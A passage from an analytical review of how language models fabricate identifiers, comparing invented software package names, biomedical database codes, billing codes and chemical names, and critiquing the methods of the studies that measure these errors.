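About 86% of the invented Rust names are within five edits of a real crate, while nearly half of the invented Python names are at least six edits from any real package. Zheng and colleagues contrast the Rust result with both Python and JavaScript, but Spracklen and colleagues measured distances only for Python.

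The Python column also counts each invented name once, while the Rust column counts every occurrence, so a single frequent name can weigh as much as hundreds of rare ones. The Rust column covers 5,647 names that occurred 13,332 times. That is more than the 10,779 errors in the main experiment, so the column probably includes runs with other models or settings. It also still contains type names such as httpresponse, which the study matches to the crate http-response.

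A name's length also limits its edit distance from real package names. A four-letter name is at most four edits from any other name of up to four letters, so any short string will seem close to a real package. A study that extracts many short names will therefore find short distances even if those names have nothing to do with real packages.

A fuller registry also shortens the distance from an invented name to the nearest real one by chance, so a model's inventions look more like near misses even if its guesses haven't changed. Suppose a botanical garden assigns codes to its flower beds at random from the 100 combinations of a letter from A to J and a digit, and a model invents a code without knowing any of the real ones. Eighteen other codes differ from the invented one by a single character. The chance that at least one of those 18 is real is 33% if the garden has two beds, 64% if it has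 five, and 88% if it has ten.

An eight-character name made of letters, digits and hyphens has about 620 strings within one edit and well over 100,000 within two. Churilov examined 104 invented names that all five models produced and found that 81 were within two edits of a registered package. Because millions of names are registered, Churilov concluded that a match within two edits "says little" and used a limit of one edit instead. Of the 104 names, 54 were within one edit of a registered package.

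To correct for chance, researchers need a baseline of random names. They could create these by recombining pieces of real package names, matching the lengths of the models' inventions and discarding any names that exist, then measure their distances to the same registry. If the models' names were closer to the registry's names than the random ones were, that would be evidence that models drew on particular real names. None of the three studies appears to have used such a baseline. A fair comparison of two registries would also require sampling the same number of names from each.

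However, chance cannot explain why the invented Rust names are closer to real names than the invented Python names are. crates.io has fewer names than PyPI, so random strings should be further from a real crate than from a real Python package. The type names, the short names and the counting of every occurrence may explain the difference instead. As they stand, the distances are weak evidence about near neighbours.

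### Names from other registries

Some invented names belong to real packages in another language. Of the invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues collected, 6,705 (8.7%) existed on npm, 181 on crates.io and 123 on RubyGems. They interpret the npm matches as a sign that models confuse Python with JavaScript.

Much of the difference between npm and crates.io could come from size. npm had 37 times as many matches, but also at least 18 times as many names. Any plausible string is more likely to exist in a registry with millions of names, whether or not the model drew on JavaScript names. A baseline of random plausible names would also help show how much of the difference comes from size.

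Deleted packages do not explain the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues found 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but were later deleted, and the models named only 133 of them.

Zheng and colleagues report a much higher share for Rust, where they judged that 38.9% of the non-module names occurring more than ten times came from another programming language or platform. They trace one example, winuser, to Windows, but it is also a module within winapi, a real Rust crate, so this may be another case of correct code.

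### Names that several models invent

Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of distinct invented names were each produced by only one model, as would be expected if models guessed at random. But the same model often repeated itself. When they reran 500 prompts that had led to a fabrication, ten times each, the invented name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

Churilov's 104 shared names are about 5% of the 2,282 distinct names that the five models invented, but they account for 42% of the mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363).

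Churilov suggests that the shared names come from training text and naming conventions. Tutorials sometimes call a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its modules, and models from different companies may be trained on the same tutorials. Four of the shared names are modules of the JavaScript framework Ember. These modules are included in Ember's main package and cannot be installed separately. Exposure to training text can therefore cause fabrication as well as prevent it, if the text repeats a name that is not in the registry.

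Models' guesses are heavily concentrated on a few names, so the fabrication rate measured by an existence check can depend more on whether those names exist than on how full the registry is.

### A registered name can still be wrong

Raj and Sahu (2026) report in *Names Can Hurt* that about half of the Python package names they flagged as suspicious were already on PyPI. They gave 300 programming requests to Llama 3.1 8B and used a larger Llama model for the cases where it failed. About a third of the requests were written to provoke invented names. Their detector flagged 179 of the 823 package names it found. Of these, 89 were not on PyPI. The other 90 were, but a classifier flagged them, mainly based on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to a GitHub page.

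At least 54 of the 90 flags seem to be ordinary import names, though Raj and Sahu describe the registered names as squats or low-quality lookalikes. The most common, with 36 flags, is pil, the name Python code uses to load the image package Pillow. Code likewise loads scikit-image as skimage and faiss-cpu as faiss. The detector took names from import statements and converted them to package names only if PyPI had no package of the same name, so it could flag correct code. The true share of fabrications that already exist on PyPI is therefore probably well below half.

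Checking that a package name exists does not confirm that it is the intended package. For example, if someone sees "import skimage" in a program and installs the package called skimage, the command succeeds but installs something other than scikit-image.

Attackers can also register an invented name and put malware in the package, which security researchers call slopsquatting. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under a name that models had invented, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Malicious packages are a particular danger if agents install them without human review.

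## Why do models recall gene symbols but invent database codes?

Researchers can ask a model for both a transparent name and an opaque code for the same gene or protein, which they can't do for software packages. For example, the gene for tumor protein p53 has the symbol TP53, while UniProt, a protein database, lists the protein as P04637.

*Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2024) tested GPT-4 on the names of nearly 4,000 human proteins. The model gave the right gene symbol for 95% of them but the right UniProt number for only 46%. The paper also tested two vocabularies with seven-digit codes. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) lists signs of disease, such as ataxia (HP:0001251), and the Gene Ontology (GO) describes what proteins do and where in the cell they occur. The last two columns of the table show how often the codes and the terms they stand for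 appear in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles.

| Requested name | Correct answers | Accuracy | Average count of the code or symbol | Average count of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol | 3,775 of 3,974 | 95% | 11,366 | 19,026 |
| UniProt number | 1,830 of 3,979 | 46% | 29 | 19,016 |
| GO code | 599 of 1,839 | 33% | 17 | 72,887 |
| HPO code | 1,504 of 18,800 | 8% | 1 | 22,255 |

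(The paper's own table gives accuracies of 67% for GO and 53% for UniProt, which are roughly the shares that GPT-4 got wrong.)

Namespace size does not explain these results. HPO has the fewest names and the lowest accuracy. GO has 43,303 concepts, about as many as there are human gene symbols, although this test covered only GO's terms for parts of the cell. UniProt covers proteins from all species, so it is far larger than the others, yet GPT-4 did better on UniProt codes than on GO or HPO codes.

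Do and colleagues did not report how many of the wrong answers were fabrications and how many were substitutions.

### Transparency or exposure?

Do and colleagues offer two explanations for the high accuracy on gene symbols. The first is that a model can work out much of a symbol from the full name, as with GFAP and "glial fibrillary acidic protein". The second is that symbols are more common in training text. The average symbol in the test appears about 390 times as often in PubMed Central as the average UniProt number, because biologists use symbols as ordinary words.

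Exposure matters for the opaque codes. GPT-4's accuracy on a code correlated at 0.31 to 0.33 with how often the code appears in articles, but at only 0.03 to 0.14 with how often the term it stands for appears. In HPO, GPT-4 gave the right code for about 57% of the 462 terms whose codes appear most often and for 7% of the other 18,338.

Frequency made no difference to how well models recalled gene symbols. Models may need little exposure to learn a transparent name, but the test included hardly any rare symbols. It covered only the most heavily annotated human proteins, and even the least common groups of symbols had counts above 100.

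In *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tried to distinguish between the two explanations by fine-tuning a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on 200 pairs from each vocabulary, each phrased five ways, then tested it on those pairs and on others left out of the training. If symbols follow learnable rules, training on some of them should improve accuracy on the rest.

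| Task | Trained pairs newly right | Other pairs newly right | Other pairs newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GO term to code | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0% | 13.9% | 6.0% |

After fine-tuning, only the gene tasks improved on pairs outside the training set, which Pericharla and colleagues attribute to the transparency of the symbols. However, the net gain from protein name to symbol was only 2.4 percentage points, because the model also forgot some symbols it had known. The symbols in the held-out pairs had already appeared in plenty of text before fine-tuning. As Pericharla and colleagues also suggest, the training may only have helped the model retrieve symbols it already knew.

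A better test would use gene symbols the naming committee approved after a model's training ended. The model would have had no exposure to them, so transparency would explain any it got right. The test could also show whether naming rules cause fabrication, because a model that had learned only the usual pattern might well write a symbol the committee had rejected, such as CASTL1.

### Why some opaque codes are easier than others

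The fine-tuned model learned 77% of its GO codes but almost none of its HPO codes, although both kinds have seven arbitrary digits and it trained on 200 of each. Pericharla and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier exposure. A model that has already partly learned which code belongs to a term needs less training to learn it fully.

*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested larger models on the same two vocabularies. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave the right code for about 9% of 18,988 HPO terms and about 17% of 4,023 GO terms for parts of the cell. How often a code appeared in articles, and how often researchers had used it to annotate a disease or protein, predicted success far better than the term's length or its place in the hierarchy.

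Exposure seems to explain the difference in accuracy between the two lists better than size does. The GO list is shorter and has the higher accuracy, but the GO terms in the test also average 209 annotations, compared with 14 for the HPO terms, so size and exposure are confounded. A model writing a GO code also has to pick from the whole of GO, which has more than twice as many codes as HPO. The explanation must be exposure to the codes rather than the terms, because the HPO terms appear in articles about eight times as often as the GO terms.

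Models have hardly any exposure to many codes. Researchers have never used 40% of HPO terms to annotate a disease, or 54% of GO terms to annotate a protein. The models gave the right code for only 0.3% of the unused HPO terms and 0.4% of the unused GO terms. Excluding unused terms raises accuracy to about 15% for HPO and 37% for GO, which widens the gap between the vocabularies.

For the same reason, scores depend heavily on which terms are tested. GPT-4o scored 36% on the 1,839 GO terms that Pericharla and colleagues used and 18% on the longer list of 4,023. If the longer list includes the shorter one, GPT-4o got only about 60 of the 2,184 additional terms right.

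Hier and colleagues also found that models did better on HPO codes that begin with three zeros, even after allowing for how often each code appears and how many annotations it has. They suggest this is because of how models split numbers into tokens. If a model reads digits in groups of three, the first group of HP:0001251 is 000. The model can produce that group by default, which leaves only four digits to recall. The effect was negligible for GO, so tokenization may not fully explain it. If HPO assigned its low numbers first, those codes may also have had more time to spread through websites and databases.

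The codes with three leading zeros also form a dense block. They make up 34% of HPO and fill about 6,500 of the block's 10,000 possible codes, or about 65%, compared with 0.2% for all seven-digit codes. Models did better in this dense block, but an existence check would also miss about two-thirds of random guesses there because they would match real codes.

Models can learn long lists of opaque codes if their training covers every code. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 74,260 descriptions and codes from ICD-10, a classification of diagnoses. Exact matches rose from less than 1% to 97%. A model therefore has the capacity to learn a list four times as long as HPO. The failure to learn 200 HPO codes was probably due to too little training on unfamiliar material.

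### Starting from the code

Models do much worse when they have to name the thing that a code stands for. Pericharla and colleagues compared both directions for GPT-4o.

| Vocabulary | From term to code or symbol | From code or symbol to term |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 95.3% | 59.7% |
| GO | 35.6% | 18.4% |
| HPO | 8.8% | 0.2% |

They suggest that articles usually print the term before the code, so models get more practice going from term to code. Strict marking may also explain part of the gap, since an answer had to match the official name exactly and a protein's name is easier to paraphrase than its symbol. Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, also found that models did poorly at naming what medical codes stand for.

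The result is even more extreme for codes from Ensembl, a genome database in which the gene TP53 is ENSG00000141510. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked for the gene symbols for 100 randomly chosen Ensembl codes. GPT-4o was right 99% of the time with web access but wrong 99% of the time without it, and without it seldom answered that it did not know.

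GPT-4o gave the right gene symbol for 95% of protein names but only about 1% of Ensembl codes. The answer in both tasks is a human gene symbol, so the namespace of possible answers has the same size and density. The difference must come mainly from whether the model is given a protein name or an Ensembl code, although the protein names belonged to better-known genes on average. A model that has rarely seen an Ensembl code next to its symbol cannot use its knowledge of the symbol to answer.

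Shang and colleagues also asked for the official symbols of genes known by older or alternative names. Web access again cut errors substantially. *GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 1,600 questions. The best exact-match score without databases or other tools was 15.8%. But the questions include tasks such as locating DNA sequences in the genome, so this overall score is a poor measure of how well models recall gene names.

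None of these studies tests whether models confuse genes in crowded families, such as SMIM10L1 and SMIM10L3, more often than genes with distinctive symbols. The high accuracy on symbols suggests that the existence of similar symbols does not generally prevent recall. The 199 wrong symbols GPT-4 gave in Do and colleagues' data could be used for a first check. If crowding matters, these errors should be more common for genes in large families than for genes with distinctive symbols that appear equally often in articles.

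### Three sets of billing codes

Hospital billing codes provide the best evidence in this field for an effect of namespace size. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) asked four models to produce every code that a New York hospital system had used in a year, given each code's official description. The codes came from CPT, which covers procedures, and from the US versions of ICD-9 and ICD-10, an older and a newer classification of diagnoses. The table gives GPT-4's results, including those on a sample of 200 codes per coding system, weighted towards common codes.

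| System | Codes tested | Accuracy, all codes | Accuracy, mostly common codes | Wrong codes that do not exist | Invented codes as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPT | 3,673 | 49.8% | 83.5% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| ICD-9 | 7,697 | 45.9% | 78.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| ICD-10 | 15,950 | 33.9% | 75.5% | 18.5% | 12.2% |

Accuracy over all codes falls as the list gets longer. But the typical ICD-10 code was also half as common in the hospital's records as the typical ICD-9 code. In the samples of mostly common codes, typical frequencies were similar (1,735 uses for ICD-10 and 1,512 for ICD-9), and the gap in GPT-4's accuracy between the two systems shrank from 12 percentage points to 3. This fits the idea that rarity causes much of the apparent effect of list length.

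The evidence is not conclusive, because GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro still had gaps of 7.5 points in the same samples. With only 200 codes per system, chance could explain gaps this large. ICD-10 codes are also longer, and code length was the strongest predictor of errors within ICD-10.

The large share of invented ICD-10 codes probably has a lot to do with how few of the possible strings are real codes. ICD-9 diagnosis codes have three to five characters, mostly digits. If all were digits, there would be 111,000 possible codes, and the hospital's 7,697 would fill 7% of them. ICD-10 codes have a letter followed by up to six characters. Even if those were all digits, the 74,260 codes in Hou and colleagues' list would fill only 0.3% of the possible strings. A wrong ICD-10 code is therefore less likely than a wrong ICD-9 code to match a real one.

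However, more than 80% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10 codes were real, so it was not guessing at random. About 87% of the wrong codes shared a run of at least three characters with the right one, and errors usually began after the first three characters, which identify the general category. In an ICD-9 example from Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), GPT-4 gave the code for "nodular prostate" when asked for "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction".

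GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a later test, *Automated Translation of Chronic Disease Diagnosis Codes*, where it converted 1,272 codes from the Canadian version of ICD-10 to ICD-9. When the prompt included the code's label, GPT-4 got the full code right 47.5% of the time and the first three digits right 82.7%. These errors look like interference from near neighbours, but a model could also make them if it had learned the common category but not the rare details.

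Some studies report much higher accuracy. *AI integration in nephrology* found that ChatGPT 4.0 gave the right ICD-10 code 99% of the time for kidney-related diagnoses. A narrow set of diagnoses may contain few rare codes, so this result does not contradict the lower accuracy found on thousands of codes from a whole hospital.

Recent results for other models are less encouraging. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), Llama 3 70B scored 0.18 out of 1 for exact ICD-10 codes on synthetic clinical notes. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.70 for exact codes and 0.86 when only the category had to be right. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports 3 fully correct answers out of 25. Some of the wrong answers, such as Z99.999W, had the right format but matched no real code.

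*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) comes closer to testing recall of the code alone. Its model received the official descriptions of the right codes but still scored only 44 out of 100 when it had to write the codes from memory. The paper's example of an invented code is M54.50, where the answer key had M54.5, but M54.50 is a real code that replaced M54.5 in the United States in October 2021. At least some of the codes counted as invented may therefore be correct codes from a newer release.

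### Invented SNOMED CT codes

Born and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of fabrication by more recent models. They asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist in the current US release. The table shows the results when the models received the exact phrases to code.

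| Model | Right code | Real code that differs from the label | Code that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |

Counting each distinct code once raises the share of invented codes to between 19% and 55%, depending on the model and the task, because the models repeated common real codes many times, while most invented codes appeared only a few times each. Counting every occurrence shows how often a user would meet an invented code, while counting distinct codes shows how varied the inventions are.

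The models invented codes slightly more often when they received a list of phrases than when they chose the phrases themselves. Born and colleagues call this paradoxical, but their instructions probably explain it. The models had to give a numeric code for every phrase on a list they received, but they could skip phrases they had no code for when choosing their own.

Only about 1% to 4% of the distinct invented codes had a valid format, although a random check digit would be correct 10% of the time. One possible reason is that many inventions are real codes with one wrong digit, an error that SNOMED CT's check-digit formula always catches. Another is that most short codes with a correct check digit are already in use, so a guess that satisfies the formula usually matches a real code. A program could reject almost all of the invented codes by checking their format, without consulting the official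 list.

A format check would still accept codes that SNOMED CT has retired. These made up about 4% to 5% of the distinct codes, and Born and colleagues evidently counted them as existing.

The results may make general-purpose models look worse than they are. Born and colleagues work for emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system. That system produced many of the labels used for marking, which they acknowledge favours their product. Many answers that differed from the labels were also close in meaning, such as a slightly broader concept. These problems affect the accuracy figures much more than the fabrication rates, which depend only on whether a code is on the official list. Newer models may also do better, since Claude Fable 5.2 scores much higher on general factual tests.

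### Frequent terms with unfamiliar codes

Models invented codes most often for blood-test abbreviations, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell) and RDW (how much red blood cells vary in size). These abbreviations are extremely common in hospital notes, so the result seems to contradict the finding that exposure prevents errors. Born and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a concept appears in 100,000 discharge summaries and how often models invent a code for it.

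The two studies seem to conflict because only Do and colleagues measured exposure to codes. Doctors write "hypertension" in their notes, not 38341003, so a concept can be common in notes while its code is rare in training text. Both studies found that the frequency of terms hardly mattered, but Do and colleagues also found that the frequency of codes did.

GPT-5.2's answers for blood tests fit this explanation. It often gave codes from LOINC, another vocabulary that many laboratories use for test results. For MCV, it sometimes gave 787-2, a correct LOINC code for that measurement. The model had apparently learned a code for the test, but from the wrong namespace.

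Soroush and colleagues did find that models did better on codes that were common in hospital records. However, they counted billing codes, and the codes hospitals use most probably also appear most often in coding guides and on websites. They also used the logarithm of each count, while Born and colleagues appear to have used raw counts. With raw counts, a few very common concepts can hide a relationship among the rest.

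### Choosing among retrieved codes

Born and colleagues also tested retrieval. A model picked out the medical phrases, a search program found the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose one. This almost eliminated fabrication. GPT-5.2 invented no codes, and each of the two Claude models invented one. But precision, the share of the models' answers that matched the labels, was only 16% to 20%.

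The paper's precision figures with and without retrieval probably measure different things, so they may not show that retrieval made the models much worse. The same models had a reported precision of 68% to 72% when they chose phrases and wrote codes from memory. Without retrieval, GPT-5.2 supposedly found 45% of the labelled items, yet it gave the right code for only 30% when it received the exact phrases. The higher figures may therefore count a phrase as correct even if its code is wrong. Retrieval improved all three models on a separate measure of how well the coded text overlapped with the labels, with GPT-5.2's score rising from 5.4% to 11.7%.

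Accuracy with retrieval was still poor. The search program compared phrases with full concept names, so it may have found few good candidates for abbreviations such as MCH. If the right concept is not among the five candidates, a model that has to choose one will give a real code for the wrong concept.

Retrieval worked much better on a simpler task. de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, gave 33 models short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese and asked for codes from a classification used in primary care. A search over 73,563 labelled concepts supplied the candidates. Of the 33 models, 28 had an F1 score above 0.8, and most invented almost no codes. The task was simpler because the phrases were already picked out and primary-care codes are much less detailed than SNOMED CT's. But the models rarely declined to answer,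 and *Large language models as medical code selectors*, the journal version, reports that a model could choose a code even for an unintelligible expression.

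## Are chemical names, which are built by rule, fabricated differently?

A model can give the right medical code for ataxia only if it has learned that code. But it can work out many chemical names from the molecule's structure, even if those names appear nowhere in its training text. If a rule can replace a stored list, a larger namespace need not take up more memory.

### Three ways to name a compound

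An *IUPAC name* describes a molecule's structure in words, following the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. *SMILES* is a notation for writing the structure as a string of characters that software can read. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose side branches, and the string omits most hydrogen atoms. CAS numbers are codes that don't describe the molecule's structure.

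To name the molecule CCC(CC)O, a chemist finds the longest chain of carbon atoms, which has five ("pentan-"). The oxygen and a hydrogen atom not shown in the string make the molecule an alcohol ("-ol"). The oxygen is attached to the third carbon, so the name is pentan-3-ol. Moving the oxygen along the chain gives two other compounds.

| IUPAC name | SMILES | CAS number |
|---|---|---|
| pentan-1-ol | CCCCCO | 71-41-0 |
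| pentan-2-ol | CCCC(C)O | 6032-29-7 |
| pentan-3-ol | CCC(CC)O | 584-02-1 |

Pentan-1-ol, pentan-2-ol and pentan-3-ol are real chemicals. They are isomers, which means they share a formula (C5H12O) but differ in structure. Their names differ by a single digit, while their CAS numbers have little in common.

Suppose a model gets everything in "pentan-3-ol" right except the number, which it picks at random from 1 to 9. The digits 4 and 5 break the rule that counting starts from the nearer end of the chain, but they still describe pentan-2-ol and pentan-1-ol. The digits 6 to 9 refer to carbons that the chain does not have. Of the nine digits, one is therefore right, four describe the wrong compound and four describe no compound. If the model picked only numbers that fit the chain, it would never name an impossible molecule, but it would name the wrong compound 80% of the time.

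For IUPAC names, a fabrication is a name that describes no possible molecule, and a substitution is a name that describes the wrong molecule. A stricter existence check would require that somebody has made or recorded the molecule, and many names that follow the rules would fail it.

### Replacing a list with a rule

The number of possible isomers rises quickly with the size of the molecule. Alkanes consist of carbon and hydrogen atoms joined by single bonds, with no rings. There are 75 alkanes with ten carbons, 366,319 with twenty and about 4.1 billion with thirty, ignoring isomers that differ only in their three-dimensional arrangement. Storing an arbitrary code for every 30-carbon alkane would take about 130 billion bits, roughly nine times what a model with 7 billion parameters can hold at 2 bits per parameter. Yet the rules for naming these alkanes are almost the same as for those with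 ten carbons.

*NISPO* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) tests how well a rule-based program can name molecules. Coding agents running GPT-5.5 wrote the program, and the researchers ran it on 103 million molecules from PubChem, a public database. They checked each name by converting it back into a structure with OPSIN, an existing program. The structure matched the original molecule 98.1% of the time, and naming took about 10 milliseconds per molecule.

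One of the program's files has 22,203 lines. At 40 characters a line, that is about 7 million bits, or 0.07 bits per molecule in the test. Even if the whole program were ten times as long as this file, it would take up less than one bit per molecule, while storing an arbitrary code for each molecule would take about 27 bits.

A language model that builds a chemical name by rule has to get every step right. Suppose a name takes 20 decisions, such as which chain is longest and where to start counting. If the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will get 0.98^20, or 67%, of such names right. With 40 decisions, this falls to 45%. Errors should therefore become more common as molecules get more complex, even if the number of valid names stays the same.

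### From zero to almost half

Early general-purpose models could hardly convert between SMILES strings and IUPAC names. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (Guo, Guo et al., 2023) tested five models, including GPT-4, on 100 molecules. None produced a correct IUPAC name from SMILES, and the best accuracy from name to SMILES was 1.4%.

One of GPT-4's answers was "ethyl 2-methyl-5-oxo-2-azahept-4-en-3-oate". It looks like a proper name, but it is a true fabrication because it would require two carbon atoms with five bonds each, and carbon forms only four. When GPT-4 had to convert the same compound's correct name into SMILES, it wrote a valid string for a different molecule, with one oxygen atom too few.

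Guo and colleagues counted a name as correct only if it exactly matched the one in PubChem, although a molecule can have several valid names. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) instead accepted any name that OPSIN converted back to the right molecule. GPT-4o still got none of 100 names right, so strict marking was not the only reason for the early zeros. Models trained to reason before answering did much better, with Gemini 2.5 Pro getting up to 44% right.

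OpenAI's o3-mini also improved with more reasoning, naming 10% of the molecules correctly at its low reasoning setting, 18% at medium and 29% at high. This improvement is to be expected if the model computes names rather than recalling them. Reasoning also gives a model the chance to catch its mistakes. In one case, o3-mini wrote a wrong IUPAC name while working on a question about a chemical reaction, then checked and corrected it.

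In the largest recent test, *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) evaluated GPT-5 on 9,201 molecules that entered PubChem in the last three months of 2025, after the model's release. GPT-5 correctly converted 43.7% of the names to SMILES and 43.5% of the SMILES strings to names. It had probably never seen most of these names, so it must have worked them out. Models can't work out opaque codes this way, as their failures on rarely used medical codes showed.

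The table compares these results with two tests of specialised models. *Chem-R* and *BioMatrix* each introduce a small model trained for chemical or biological tasks.

| Source | Model | Name to SMILES | SMILES to name | Which names count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.4% | 0% | exact match only |
| *Chem-R* (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 1% | exact match only |
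| *Chem-R* | Chem-R, 8 billion parameters | 47% | 51% | exact match only |
| Runcie and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 35% to 44% | any name for the right molecule |
| Runcie and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5 | 43.7% | 43.5% | any name for the right molecule |
| *BioMatrix* (2026) | BioMatrix, 4 billion parameters | 93% | 55% | exact match only |

The two results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much the marking can matter, although the molecules also differed. The BioMatrix results suggest that converting names does not require a large model. The 44% figure probably understates what current models can do, because GPT-5 ran without tools at its low reasoning setting and stronger models have appeared since.

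### What makes a name hard to write

Runcie and colleagues also had GPT-5 invent molecules that met certain conditions, such as having two rings and a set number of bonds between particular atoms. The model wrote its answers as IUPAC names, SMILES or MolJSON, a new format that lists a molecule's atoms and bonds. The table shows how often its answers met all the conditions.

| Molecule | IUPAC name | SMILES | MolJSON |
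|---|---|---|---|
| No rings | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| One ring | 97% | 67% | 100% |
| Two separate rings | 70% | 64% | 96% |
| Two rings sharing a bond | 56% | 42% | 92% |
| Two rings sharing one atom | 57% | 57% | 90% |

The conditions were the same for all three formats, so the same number of molecules would satisfy them. GPT-5 could evidently design a suitable molecule in most cases but often failed to write it as a name or a SMILES string. Similarly, in the conversion test, GPT-5 correctly converted 92.3% of SMILES strings to MolJSON but only 43.5% to IUPAC names. Neither the number of possible molecules nor their similarity can explain this gap, because both conversions used the same molecules. Greater exposure to MolJSON cannot explain it either, since MolJSON was new and IUPAC names are common in chemical text.

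In the conversion test, GPT-5 also made more errors on molecules with more atoms, even among molecules without rings. This fits the idea that longer computations produce more errors, but larger molecules also have many more isomers, so namespace density could contribute.

The 2025 study by the same group helps somewhat to separate the two explanations. It tested whether o3-mini could number the positions of three halogen atoms attached to a ring system. The model was right at least 80% of the time on benzene and pyridine, which are single rings, but only about 20% of the time on naphthalene and quinoline, which each have two rings sharing a bond.

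Three different halogens can be arranged in 10 ways on benzene, 30 on pyridine, 84 on naphthalene and 210 on quinoline. Accuracy stayed at 80% or above when the number of arrangements rose from 10 to 30, but fell by about 60 percentage points when it rose from 30 to 84, a slightly smaller proportional increase. The numbering rules for joined rings therefore seem to reduce accuracy more than the number of alternatives does. Runcie and colleagues likewise concluded that the parts a molecule contains matter more than its size alone.

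### Are the wrong answers near misses?

Because so many isomers exist, a name with a small error often describes a different molecule rather than an impossible one. *MolErr2Fix* (2025) collects errors in models' descriptions of molecules. In one case, a model called pentan-3-ol "2-butanol", which is a real alcohol with one fewer carbon. The collection has a separate category for wrong position numbers.

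Researchers usually measure how close two molecules are with the *Tanimoto similarity*, which divides the number of structural features they share by the number found in either. A score of 1 means all the features match. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, asked models to write molecules that matched a description in words. When GPT-5.4-Mini used SMILES, 91.6% of its answers were valid molecules, but their average similarity to the right one was 0.61. Valid answers were therefore often wrong, and many were probably not close.

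Raja and colleagues also had another model sort the errors for ten descriptions. With SMILES, a common error was the wrong *scaffold* (the molecule's central framework), which is a much larger mistake than one wrong position number. Ten descriptions are too few to show how common each kind of error is.

Near misses seem more common when a model is given an image of the structure. *COMO* (2026) introduces a model that converts drawings of molecules to SMILES. On three collections of real drawings, the average similarity between its wrong answers and the reference answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.82, though some of the reference answers were wrong. But this model copies a structure from an image, so its errors may differ from those of a language model that has to work out a name.

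Even a high similarity would not show that near neighbours cause errors, because a model that makes one wrong decision out of twenty will usually produce a similar molecule regardless of how many isomers the correct molecule has. To test for crowding, researchers could compare molecules that require equally long computations but have different numbers of isomers. None of these studies appears to have done so.

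### When the name does not contain the structure

Common names and brand names often reveal little about a molecule's structure. A model cannot work out the IUPAC name of quinine from the word "quinine", so it has to recall the structure first. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on such conversions. Accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 78.8% for IUPAC names and from 29.4% to 56.6% for SMILES. These questions were part of a set of only 50, so small differences between models mean little.

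Exposure matters much more for this kind of question. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) compared the molecular formulas that four models gave for familiar and recent compounds. The error rate was 0% for well-known compounds and 58% for recent ones, including new drugs such as sotorasib. GPT-5.5 got 1% of the formulas wrong, while Qwen3-235B got 46% wrong. However, a formula doesn't identify a single compound as a name does, because all of a molecule's isomers share it.

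*Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) introduces a test in which models answer the same questions about 896 drugs, with each drug identified by its common name, IUPAC name or SMILES string. The test can show whether a model fails to connect one of a drug's names with information it has learned about the drug. But the questions supply the names, so the test does not measure how often models invent them.

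No published study appears to have measured how often language models invent opaque chemical identifiers, such as CAS numbers or PubChem IDs, when they can't look them up. CAS numbers are also harder to check than IUPAC names. According to *EPA's DSSTox database*, a paper on a US government collection of chemical data, only a record in the commercial CAS database can confirm that a CAS number is valid.

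*CAS Common Chemistry in 2021* notes that it is hard to ensure that CAS numbers from unofficial sources match the right substances. A model could therefore remember its training text perfectly and still give a wrong number, because the text had the wrong number.

PubChem IDs would be easier to test because the records are public. Researchers could give a model the structures of a set of compounds and ask for each compound's IUPAC name and PubChem ID. If models construct names by rule instead of recalling them, accuracy on the IDs should drop sharply for compounds that rarely appear in text, while accuracy on the names should depend mainly on how complex the molecules are.

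## What do invented legal and scholarly citations show?

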